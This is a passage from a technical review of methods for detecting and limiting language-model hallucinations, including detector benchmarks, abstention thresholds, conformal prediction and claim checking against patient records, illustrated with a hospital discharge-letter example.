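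The cost test also gives a rough idea of how many labels a trained detector needs. SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.58 with at most 100 examples per dataset, about 60 of them for training, compared with 0.72 on the same four datasets in the main test. The lower figure is imprecise because only about 20 answers per dataset remained for testing, but a hospital with a few dozen labelled examples shouldn't expect the scores in the table.

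Semantic entropy scored surprisingly low, averaging 0.58 to 0.62, compared with 0.790 in the *Nature* study. On SVAMP, a set of school maths questions, it scored between 0.50 and 0.69, whereas Ciosek and colleagues had measured 0.85 to 0.87 with five samples. This is probably because the models in OpenHalDet wrote out their reasoning, and the software compared these full texts instead of only the final answers. Li and colleagues also weighted each sample by its total probability, without the correction for length that Farquhar and colleagues use. The low scores therefore reflect this version of the method more than semantic entropy in general.

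### How the scoring method changes the score

Every AUROC depends on labels that state which answers are wrong. If the judge makes mistakes that have nothing to do with the detector's score, they pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

If 20% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and 10% of those labelled right are actually wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 will have a measured AUROC of 0.71. Labelling errors may explain part of the low scores on summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can mention different facts. GPT-4o-mini also labelled the computer code, although running the code would have been a more direct test.

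Mistakes in judging answers can instead raise the measured AUROC when they depend on the same features as the detector's score. A common way to judge answers without a person or a language model is to count how many words they share with a reference. If the reference is "protamine" and a model answers "Protamine sulfate reverses heparin, given slowly by vein", the answer is right, but only one of its eight words matches. The usual overlap score, which combines the shares of matching words in the answer and the reference, is 0.22 out of 1. If the reference is "bisoprolol 1.25 mg once daily" and the model writes "bisoprolol 5 mg once daily", four of the five words match and the score is 0.8, even though the answer gives four times the correct dose.

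*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) argues that word-overlap scoring inflated earlier results for hallucination detectors. With a cut-off of 0.5, this scoring can label a right answer wrong and a wrong answer right. It also tends to penalise long answers, so a detector that only measures length will often match its labels and appear accurate.

Length can predict hallucinations even when the labels are good. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 measures of uncertainty on three older open models and four tasks. For one task, RAGTruth, people had marked every unsupported passage in answers based on supplied documents. For Llama-2-13B, counting tokens gave an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 measures. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

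Longer texts give a model more chances to be wrong, so a detector could learn to flag longer letters without showing the doctor which line is wrong. Agnimo and colleagues therefore also compared answers of similar length. The probability of the whole answer still had some value for Mistral-7B, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but it fell to chance or below for both Llama models.

The choice of language model as judge mattered less. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced the judge on the three tasks without human labels, the new one labelled fewer long answers as hallucinated, but the comparison between measures barely changed. However, two judges can make the same mistakes, which this test would not reveal.

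OpenHalDet also used the test answers to decide whether a high or a low score should count as risky, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. No AUROC in its main results is below 0.5. A hospital has to decide whether high or low scores count as risky before it knows which letters are wrong.

Some of its test sets also seem to be very small. For one Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, every AUROC is a multiple of 1/128. A test with only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer would produce such scores if ties counted as half. The self-judgement method's score of 0.97 on that set could therefore rest on very few answers.

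### Moving a detector to a new subject

SAPLMA's scores in OpenHalDet come from training and testing on the same dataset. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, instead trained detectors on one of six datasets and tested them on the other five. They repeated this for each training set, using the same four Llama and Qwen models. The table gives the average AUROCs:

| Detector | Needs training | AUROC on other datasets |
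|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.60–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.62–0.67 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Yes | 0.52–0.53 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.57–0.58 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.70–0.71 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.74–0.75 |
| SpikeScore, the team's own method | Yes | 0.75–0.79 |

SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe did worse than untrained methods after the change of subject. The performance of PRISM, which adds an instruction to the prompt before it reads the hidden states, fell less. If a dose probe behaved like SAPLMA, moving it from the adult wards to the children's ward could leave it little better than guessing.

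SpikeScore works by continuing the conversation. After the model answers, software sends follow-up prompts until there are 20 answers in total, and a trained probe such as SAPLMA scores each one. SpikeScore is the sharpest bend in this series:

SpikeScore = max over k of |Sₖ₊₁ − 2Sₖ + Sₖ₋₁|

Here Sₖ is the probe's score for answer k. The bend is 0.2 for successive scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and 1.5 for scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. Deng and colleagues found that models that start from a false answer tend to contradict themselves later, so the score jumps. The probe's typical score may differ between subjects, but adding a constant to every score doesn't change the bend.

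The team supports this with a theorem. Let m be the average SpikeScore of right answers and s its standard deviation. In the team's data, wrong answers had an average above 2m and a standard deviation of at most 2.5s, and s was at most 0.2m. A random wrong answer therefore scores at least m higher than a random right answer on average, and the variance of the difference is at most s² + 6.25s² = 7.25 × 0.04m² = 0.29m². By a standard inequality, the chance that the wrong answer scores higher is at least 1/(1 + 0.29), or about 0.775.

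This chance is the AUROC, so the theorem would guarantee a useful detector wherever those three conditions hold. But the team measured the conditions on its own datasets, and they cannot be assumed to hold for discharge letters. For the model on which the team measured them, three of the six AUROCs were slightly below 0.775, and the lowest was 0.745. The theorem applies to the pooled test datasets, while the AUROCs are averages over them, which may explain the difference.

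SpikeScore is promising, but the evidence comes from its inventors. Its advantage over the ICR Probe on the smallest Llama model was only 0.001. SpikeScore also needs hidden states, labelled answers from at least one subject, and 19 more answers for every answer it checks.

The ICR Probe's results are puzzling too, because a detector should not normally do better on a new subject than on the one it was trained on. The probe averaged about 0.74 here on unfamiliar subjects, but about 0.6 in OpenHalDet when trained and tested on the same subject. The two papers share several researchers and used the same four models. The difference probably comes from the datasets or from how each team built the probe, and it is larger than most of the gaps between competing detectors.

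Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's τ to test whether detectors keep their ranking when the task or the model changes. When only the task changed, τ averaged just 0.09 to 0.13, so the better of two detectors on one task was also better on another only about 55% of the time. When only the model changed, τ was 0.71 for long factual texts and 0.66 for short factual questions, but 0.34 for answers based on documents. A hospital therefore can't use detectors' results on trivia to choose one for letters.

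Poor results were more consistent than good ones. The Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were among the five worst measures in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer may not look unusual, because it is still typical of the model's output. The distance may still be useful for its original purpose of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

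### Which errors the detectors miss

An average over all wrong answers can hide a type of error that a detector almost never catches. Kim and colleagues therefore scored 14 detection and correction methods separately on unrecoverable errors, recoverable errors and questions on which the model expressed doubt. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on two sets of short factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They also asked the methods' original authors to help verify the implementations.

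Seven of the methods rely on some measure of uncertainty. The table gives their average results under the two sets of instructions that the team used to sort the errors:

| | Unrecoverable errors | Recoverable errors | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk score, answer-only instructions | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Average risk score, "I don't know" allowed | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
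| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors always received the original question, so the added instruction changed only how the team sorted the errors. Only 4% of the errors still counted as unrecoverable, and the detectors missed half of those. Weighted by how common each error type was, the overall miss rate was about 35%, so that average alone would have hidden the higher miss rate for unrecoverable errors.

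The rate also varies widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points around the 50.4%. Some methods caught most of these errors and others caught very few. This group has few questions and only seven methods were tested, so the 50.4% is a reason for caution but not a reliable rate for planning.

Kim and colleagues treat the high scores for expressed doubt as a failure, because an openly uncertain answer is not a hallucination. This is fair when the answer itself expresses doubt, but their label can also cover confident false answers, which a hospital would want a detector to flag.

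The best signal depended on the type of error. Methods that use stated confidence were best at detecting questions with expressed doubt and worst at detecting unrecoverable errors, which contain no words of doubt. Methods that read internal states were the best uncertainty-based detectors of unrecoverable errors. Comparing repeated answers worked best for correcting recoverable errors. Each group contained two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

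For the discharge system, this suggests using repeated answers to find doses that vary between drafts. A probe on internal states has a better chance of catching a wrong dose that never varies, if the hospital has labelled errors from its own wards. A text search can find lines in which the model has written "please confirm". However, detecting a wrong dose doesn't supply the right one. The seven uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of recoverable errors but no more than 4% of unrecoverable ones.

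Both models are small by 2026 standards, and none of these comparisons covers a leading commercial product. Newer models may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may not be as easy to detect. Kim and colleagues expect that, as models get better at expressing uncertainty, a larger share of their remaining errors will be confident ones.

Tests on short questions also miss much of what a hospital needs to check. The answer to a trivia question usually contains one fact from the model's training, while a letter contains many facts from the patient's notes. The model can misread a note, attach a dose to the wrong drug or leave out a warning. None of the methods was tested on finding one wrong dose in an otherwise correct letter about a real patient.

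### What AUROC hides when few misses are acceptable

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. If a missed error can kill, the relevant number is how many right answers a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch nearly all the errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width:

| AUROC | Right answers flagged to catch 95% of errors | To catch 99% |
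|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 68% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 50% |

Most of the best detectors in OpenHalDet have results close to those in the first row of the table. A doctor using one of these detectors to catch 99% of the wrong dose lines would still have to check almost every line.

Real scores don't follow neat bell curves, and two detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently. For example, a detector could score 90% of the errors above every right answer, but the other 10% below every right answer because the model repeats those errors in every sample. Its AUROC would be 0.90, and it could catch 90% of the errors with no false alarms. To catch 95%, it would have to flag every right answer, whereas the bell-curve detector with the same AUROC would flag 43% of them.

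A hospital should therefore measure false alarms at the miss rate it can accept, using errors from its own letters. Even if a detector catches all 40 wrong lines in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the hospital would need a test with about 60 errors in which the detector misses none. If 2% of dose lines are wrong, a pharmacist would have to check about 3,000 lines to find that many errors.

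## Declining to answer, and statistical limits on error

When a dose line looks too doubtful, the discharge system can leave it blank for the doctor to fill in. A simple formula sets the threshold for leaving it blank, based on how much worse a wrong dose is than a blank.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns on average

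p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with L = 3, 90% with L = 9, and 99% with L = 99.

A hospital can work out L from the losses it has assigned. In the earlier example, a fourfold dose of bisoprolol had a loss of 10, and leaving the dose to the doctor had a loss of 0.5. Compared with abstaining, the right dose reduces the loss by 0.5 and the fourfold dose increases it by 9.5, so L is 9.5/0.5 = 19 and the threshold is 95%. The model's most probable dose had a probability of only 0.55, so the system should leave the line blank. For a mild laxative, a wrong dose might have a loss of 1. If abstaining still has a loss of 0.5, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

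Penalising errors to encourage abstention is an old idea, for which Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. But the rule only works if p is accurate. If L is 9 and a model claims 95% confidence in every dose but gets 75% of them right, it will answer every time and lose an average of 1.5 points per line.

### Answering less often to make fewer errors

Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate on the questions answered, but it also leaves more of them to a person. For example, suppose a calibrated model writes 1,000 dose lines, 600 with 99% confidence, 200 with 95%, 100 with 80% and 100 with 50%:

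| Lowest confidence accepted | Lines answered | Wrong | Error rate | Score if L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% | 140 |
| 80% | 900 | 36 | 4.0% | 540 |
| 95% | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 640 |
| 99% | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 540 |

Accepting the 95% lines and rejecting the 80% ones gives the best score, as expected with a 90% threshold. Accepting only the 99% lines would halve the error rate again, but doctors would have to write 200 more lines by hand, 190 of which the model would have got right. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the error rate would stay at about 8.6% at every threshold.

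GPT-5-mini showed the same trade-off in two runs on SimpleQA's obscure factual questions. When Kalai and colleagues asked the questions without further instructions, the model answered 37% of them, and 57% of its answers were wrong. When they told it that only right answers earned credit and that it should guess if unsure, it answered 98.5%, and 78% of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, the second run produced about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones than the first.

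The model was therefore right on only about one in ten of the questions it had first declined, so abstaining on them was better for any penalty above about 0.1. But even in the first run, wrong answers outnumbered right ones, so at a penalty of 1 the model would have scored higher by never answering.

### Telling a model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether leading models adjust when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave the same 4,326 questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, without scoring rules and with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The instructions expressed each penalty as credit for abstaining, which gives the same confidence threshold for answering. If abstaining earns 90% of the credit for a right answer, guessing has a higher expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

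With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, worse than a model that never answers. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means fewer than 90% of the answers the model gave were right.

The team then added a consistency check. The model answers each question twice, and the same model judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the software returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table gives the results without scoring rules. The wrong shares are again derived from rounded scores:

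| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three models and a third from Claude, which already abstained often. It also removed some right answers, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the scoring rules, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of 1, for example, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.18 to 0.30. (At a penalty of 0, where abstaining can't help, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

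Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty. A hospital's software could add one to every prompt, but the negative scores suggest the model would still answer too often. The consistency check, like other methods that compare repeated answers, misses errors the model makes consistently, and about 13% of the answers Gemini gave were still wrong. Neither method lets a hospital choose an error rate in advance.

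### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from labelled cases instead of relying on the model's own confidence. The common version, split conformal prediction, returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often, on average, the set contains the right one. It has four steps:

1. Choose a score that is higher for answers the model finds less plausible, such as 1 minus the answer's probability.
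2. Collect n labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the right answer in each. These are the calibration cases.
3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, where α is the error limit, and round up to a whole number k. The threshold is the k-th smallest score.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose a pharmacist labels 99 dose lines, and the hospital accepts that 10% of sets will miss the right dose. Then k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new line comes from the same source as the other 99, the unknown score of its right dose is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places the score is at or below the threshold, so the set has a 90% chance of containing the right dose.

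If the threshold is 0.90, the system keeps every dose with a probability of at least 0.10. For the bisoprolol line, it drops 10 mg but keeps 5 mg, 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg. Since three doses remain, it leaves the line blank. When the notes state the dose, the model might give it a probability of 0.98, so only that dose remains and the system writes it.

The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model gets a higher threshold and larger sets, so the system leaves more lines blank.

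However, the 10% limit applies to all lines, not just those the system fills in. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sets omit the right dose. If 400 sets contain a single dose and all 100 errors are among them, a quarter of the doses the system fills in are wrong, even though the guarantee holds. The hospital therefore has to measure the error rate on those lines separately.

A strict limit also needs many labelled cases. There is a k-th smallest score only if k is no larger than n, which requires

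(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, so n ≥ 1/α − 1

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, and the system keeps every possible dose on every line. With exactly 9,999, the threshold is the highest score, so one mislabelled case could make the sets too large to be useful.

The 3/n bound would require about 30,000 error-free cases for the same limit, because it gives 95% confidence in the result of one test, whereas the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, the true share of sets that contain the right dose has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across samples.

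### Deleting doubtful claims from a text

A discharge letter has too many plausible versions for a set of them all to be useful. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead delete doubtful claims from a single text until the rest meet a factuality target. A language model splits the text into claims, the software scores each one and deletes those below a threshold, and the model merges the rest.

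In the best-performing version, the score is the number of fresh samples, out of five, that contain the claim. Suppose a letter has four claims:

| Claim | Samples that contain it | True? |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has heart failure | 5 | Yes |
| The team restarted bisoprolol | 4 | Yes |
| The dose is 5 mg | 3 | No |
| She has a clinic visit in two weeks | 2 | Yes |

The threshold has to be above 3 to remove the false dose, and this also removes the clinic visit. During calibration, the software finds the lowest safe threshold for each labelled text and takes the k-th smallest, as in step 3. With a limit of 10%, a new text will then contain no false claim at least 90% of the time.

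Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 requests for biographies, 50 questions from Google searches and 50 maths problems. They labelled the claims themselves because they found many errors in earlier labels by paid online workers. Filtering out around half of the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from less than a third to about 80%. For search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 percentage points. The gain on maths was similar, but required removing only about a tenth of the claims. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter deleted his birth date and a claim about award nominations but kept claims about his newspaper, books and teaching.

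The team also split each dataset in half 1,000 times, calibrating on 25 texts and testing on the other 25. Average factuality was close to the target, but results from individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A hospital that calibrates once on such a small sample could end up well below its target.

Deleting claims can also be dangerous in a discharge letter. If the filter deletes "stop taking ramipril", every remaining claim may be true, but the patient may keep taking the drug. A check that only tests whether the remaining claims are true would also accept an empty letter. A hospital should therefore mark doubtful lines for the doctor instead of deleting them.

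*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much useful text remains after filtering when the model has a reference document. It reported how often the filter left nothing, and how often the remaining text had enough correct information to answer the question. At strict targets, the filter kept few of the true claims, whichever scoring method it used.

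The method can also remove steps that an argument depends on. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) explains that the method accepts a text if each claim, taken on its own, is supported by the truth. In a dose calculation, the filter could delete the child's weight and keep the total, leaving the doctor unable to check the dose.

### KnowNo, a robot that asks for help

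*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter. A language model, Google's PaLM 2, proposes four actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction removes the implausible ones. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

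The team calibrated the system on 400 labelled scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They also set a stricter internal limit, so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration samples they might have drawn. In the kitchen, they aimed for the right plan in 85% of trials. They compared KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level:

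| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target for plans and needed less help than the simpler method, but it still asked in two-thirds of trials. Only 76% of tasks succeeded, because the guarantee assumes the robot can carry out the chosen action. It also assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly and that the person answers truthfully.

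In tests without the physical robot, replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 left the share of correct plans at 87% but raised requests for help to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two options, whatever they contained. The system compensated for GPT-3.5's poor probabilities by asking for help more often.

In tasks with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent cases. KnowNo therefore treats the whole sequence as one case and scores it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. In 50 trials of sorting toy food with a robot arm, it completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%. But it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, so a person would have had to stay nearby almost all the time.

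The follow-up *LBAP* (2024) describes KnowNo mainly as a way to evaluate this problem and calls KnowNo's method a basic baseline. LBAP adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible, to bring the model's confidence closer to the robot's actual chance of success.

### What the guarantee does not cover

A conformal guarantee limits the average error rate, so it can hold even if the system often fails for one group. If the sets miss the right dose for all 50 of a hospital's children and for 50 of its 950 adults, the overall error rate is exactly 10%, which meets a 10% limit. Calibrating separately on children would prevent this. Labelled cases from nine children are enough for a finite threshold at a 10% limit, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would again take 9,999.

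The guarantee also covers only the kind of error that people labelled. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective statements as factual, so their filter does not limit unfair or misleading opinions. If a pharmacist labels doses by comparing them with the notes instead of the drug chart, the guarantee limits only disagreement with the notes, which may be wrong.

Finally, the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Otherwise, the new score is not equally likely to take each of the 100 places. A threshold calibrated on adults may fail for children, because the model may give much lower probabilities to the correct doses for children. The guarantee can also fail if the software changes, even when the patients stay the same.

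Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of such software changes on eight small language models. They varied only the temperature and the quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. This gave 12 combinations of settings. They then calibrated with each combination and used the threshold at a temperature of 0.5 with strong compression. The target was for 90% of the sets to contain the right answer:

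| Questions | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The toy example from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose calibration at temperature 2 produces a threshold that keeps every word with a probability of at least 0.15. At that temperature, "cat", "ball" and "car" have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19, so all three stay. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities are 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, so only "cat" stays. If the right word is "ball", the set misses it, although the model ranks the words in the same order as before.

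Doula and Mühlhäuser found no simple rule for predicting the damage. Some setting changes barely mattered, and others made the sets contain the right answer more often than necessary. In another test, averaged over four temperatures, the worst result for one model on DBpedia-14 was 22%. A hospital should therefore recalibrate after any software change, even one the supplier describes as only a speed improvement.

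If the settings may vary, the hospital can calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the largest threshold. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this keeps the guarantee for every combination the hospital has tested, as long as the cases themselves are exchangeable. However, it makes the sets larger, which leaves more lines blank. Pooling the calibration cases from all the combinations did not work, as only 69% of the MMLU-Pro sets contained the right answer.

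### Guarantees for data that shift

Chen and colleagues tested the claim filter with two kinds of mismatch. In the first, they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Factuality could fall below the target, particularly at strict targets and on maths. Some scoring methods still met the target, but they removed many more true claims and did not meet it with every model.

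They then replaced some of the true claims in the test texts with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply as the number of replacements grew. When a quarter of the test claims were false replacements, calibrating on texts with the same share brought factuality back to the target, but the filter left many more answers empty. Calibrating on texts with only a tenth of the claims replaced left factuality far below the target. This fix therefore requires a good estimate of how common such errors will be.

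Weighted conformal prediction corrects for covariate shift, a change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to how much more common its kind has become:

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients were children during calibration, and half are now. A child's record gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an adult's gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. If the calibration sample has 9 children and 90 adults, their weights add up to 45 + 50 = 95. A new child adds 5, which brings the total to 100. The threshold is the lowest score for which calibration cases with that score or lower have a combined weight of at least 90.

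If the model is worst at children's doses, the nine children have the nine highest scores. The ordinary threshold, the 90th smallest of 99 scores, is below all of them, and the system would probably miss the right dose for most new children. The weighted threshold leaves out scores with a total weight of at most 5, the weight of one child, so it rises to the second-highest of the children's scores. The sets become larger, and the system leaves more lines blank.

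Weighting the calibration sample works only if the hospital knows the weights. It can count children, but it can't easily measure how much more common a certain style of note has become. The sample must also include every kind of new case. If it contained no children, no weight could make up for their absence. And if a new guideline changes the right dose, the old labels are wrong however the hospital weights them.

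Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need to know how the data have changed. It adjusts the working error limit after every case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the limit used for case t, and γ is the step size. errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, so αₜ is steady only when 10% of sets miss.

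The working limit can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because at 0 the system keeps every answer and can't miss. The adjustments therefore can't total much more than 0.9 in either direction. Over 10,000 cases with a step size of 0.01, that bound keeps the average miss rate within about 1 percentage point of the target, even if the data change unpredictably.

But the method needs the right answer soon after each case. A vehicle that predicts where another car will be in one second gets the answer a second later. In a hospital, a pharmacist would have to check every line, including those that the system was confident about. The limit on error also holds only over the long run. If the children's ward starts using the system, the first children's prediction sets will be based on the adults' threshold, and the system will adjust only after some of those sets have left out the correct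 dose.

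## Checking answers against source documents

Detectors that rely on the model's own signals can miss a wrong bisoprolol dose if the model gives it with high confidence in every draft of a letter. Comparing the letter with the patient's drug chart, which lists 1.25 mg, can expose the error because the chart doesn't depend on the model.

### Splitting a letter into claims

These checks usually have four steps. First, a language model splits the letter into claims that each state one fact. "The team restarted bisoprolol at 5 mg once daily" becomes three claims: the team restarted bisoprolol, the bisoprolol dose is 5 mg, and the patient takes bisoprolol once daily. Each claim has to name the drug, because nobody can check "the dose is 5 mg" without knowing which drug it refers to.

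Second, the software searches the source documents for passages related to each claim. It usually turns the claim and every passage into embeddings and ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the claim's embedding and b is the passage's. If a is (3, 4), the score is 24/25 = 0.96 when b is (4, 3) and 0 when b is (4, −3). Real embeddings have many more dimensions.

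Third, a language model judges whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or are silent about it, a task that researchers call natural language inference. Fourth, the software removes, corrects or flags any claim that lacks support. For the bisoprolol patient, the result might be:

| Claim | Best passage found | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team restarted bisoprolol | Ward note: bisoprolol restarted | Supported | Keep |
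| The bisoprolol dose is 5 mg | Drug chart: bisoprolol 1.25 mg | Contradicted | Show the doctor both doses |
| She takes bisoprolol once daily | Drug chart: once daily | Supported | Keep |
| She has a clinic visit in two weeks | None | Silent | Ask the doctor to confirm |

If the software could search only the ward notes, the verdict on the dose would be "silent", because the notes don't give a dose. A hospital should therefore flag silent verdicts as well as contradictions, so that the invented dose doesn't pass the check.

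### Retrieval before and after writing

Software can also retrieve documents and add them to the prompt before the model writes, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. But the model can still misrepresent a passage or fail to use it, so the letter needs checking afterwards.

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that answers doctors' questions about cancer treatment from clinical guidelines. GPT-4o writes an answer from the seven most relevant passages, splits it into claims, and checks each claim against seven newly retrieved passages. It rewrites the claims it judges false, for up to three rounds. Searching again for each claim caught more false claims than reusing the passages behind the original answer, and more of its flags were correct. Once the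 answer is written, the system can search for evidence about a particular dose, rather than only for text related to the question.

Retrieval before writing left some errors. The hardest questions came from 40 real cases discussed by a tumour board, a meeting at which specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. About 1% of the claims in those answers were hallucinations and 5% were inaccurate, although the model had received guideline passages. The table shows what the second use of retrieval achieved:

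| | Prostate cancer (used to choose settings) | Prostate and breast cancer | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False claims caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flags that were right | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 8% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

On questions that were not used to choose its settings, the check missed about half of the false claims. The paper's abstract gives a hallucination detection rate of 80%, but the results for hallucinations alone range from 0% to 50%. Those rates are imprecise because each set contained only a few hallucinations. The 50% improvement on the tumour-board cases also needs confirmation, because a single medically trained researcher rated the answers under a specialist's supervision.

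In a separate test with 20 patient cases, the check significantly raised the scores of all 16 models tested, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Smaller models generally gained more. GPT-4o did the scoring, so these results depend on its judgement. Still, they contrast with Huang and colleagues' finding that models usually became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers without outside evidence.

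Retrieval isn't always the simplest remedy. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers on hallucination and found that 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had not tested whether rewording the question would correct the error.

### Checking summaries against patient records

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested a check on clinical text. They took the records of 100 patients and had Llama 3.1 70B write a summary of each hospital stay. The same model split the summaries into claims and judged them against facts extracted from the patient's notes. It gave one of three verdicts: "supported", "not supported" (which includes partly supported and contradicted claims) and "not addressed". For comparison, three clinicians labelled each claim, and their majority vote became the reference. The team also ran the check on whole sentences instead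 of single claims:

| Unit checked in model-written summaries | VeriFact's agreement with the reference | Agreement between individual clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician at this task. The comparison is biased in VeriFact's favor because it is scored against a majority vote, which contains fewer random mistakes than the individual labels clinicians are scored against. Suppose there are only two verdicts, and each clinician independently matches the reference with probability p. Two clinicians then match each other with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 88.5% implies a p of about 94%, which is higher than VeriFact's 88.8%. For sentences, p is about 92%, so VeriFact and a typical clinician would be roughly equal.

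High agreement can also hide missed errors. In the only summary whose results the paper prints in full, VeriFact labelled 27 of 30 claims as supported. If that share were typical, a program that approved every claim would agree with the reference about 90% of the time without catching any errors.

The clinicians often disagreed about errors. When at least one of the three labelled a model-written claim "not supported", their agreement was only 34%. A two-to-one split gives agreement of one-third, because only one of the three pairs matches, so all three probably rarely agreed that a claim was unsupported. The reference labels are therefore least reliable for claims that may be unsupported, which matter most in a safety check.

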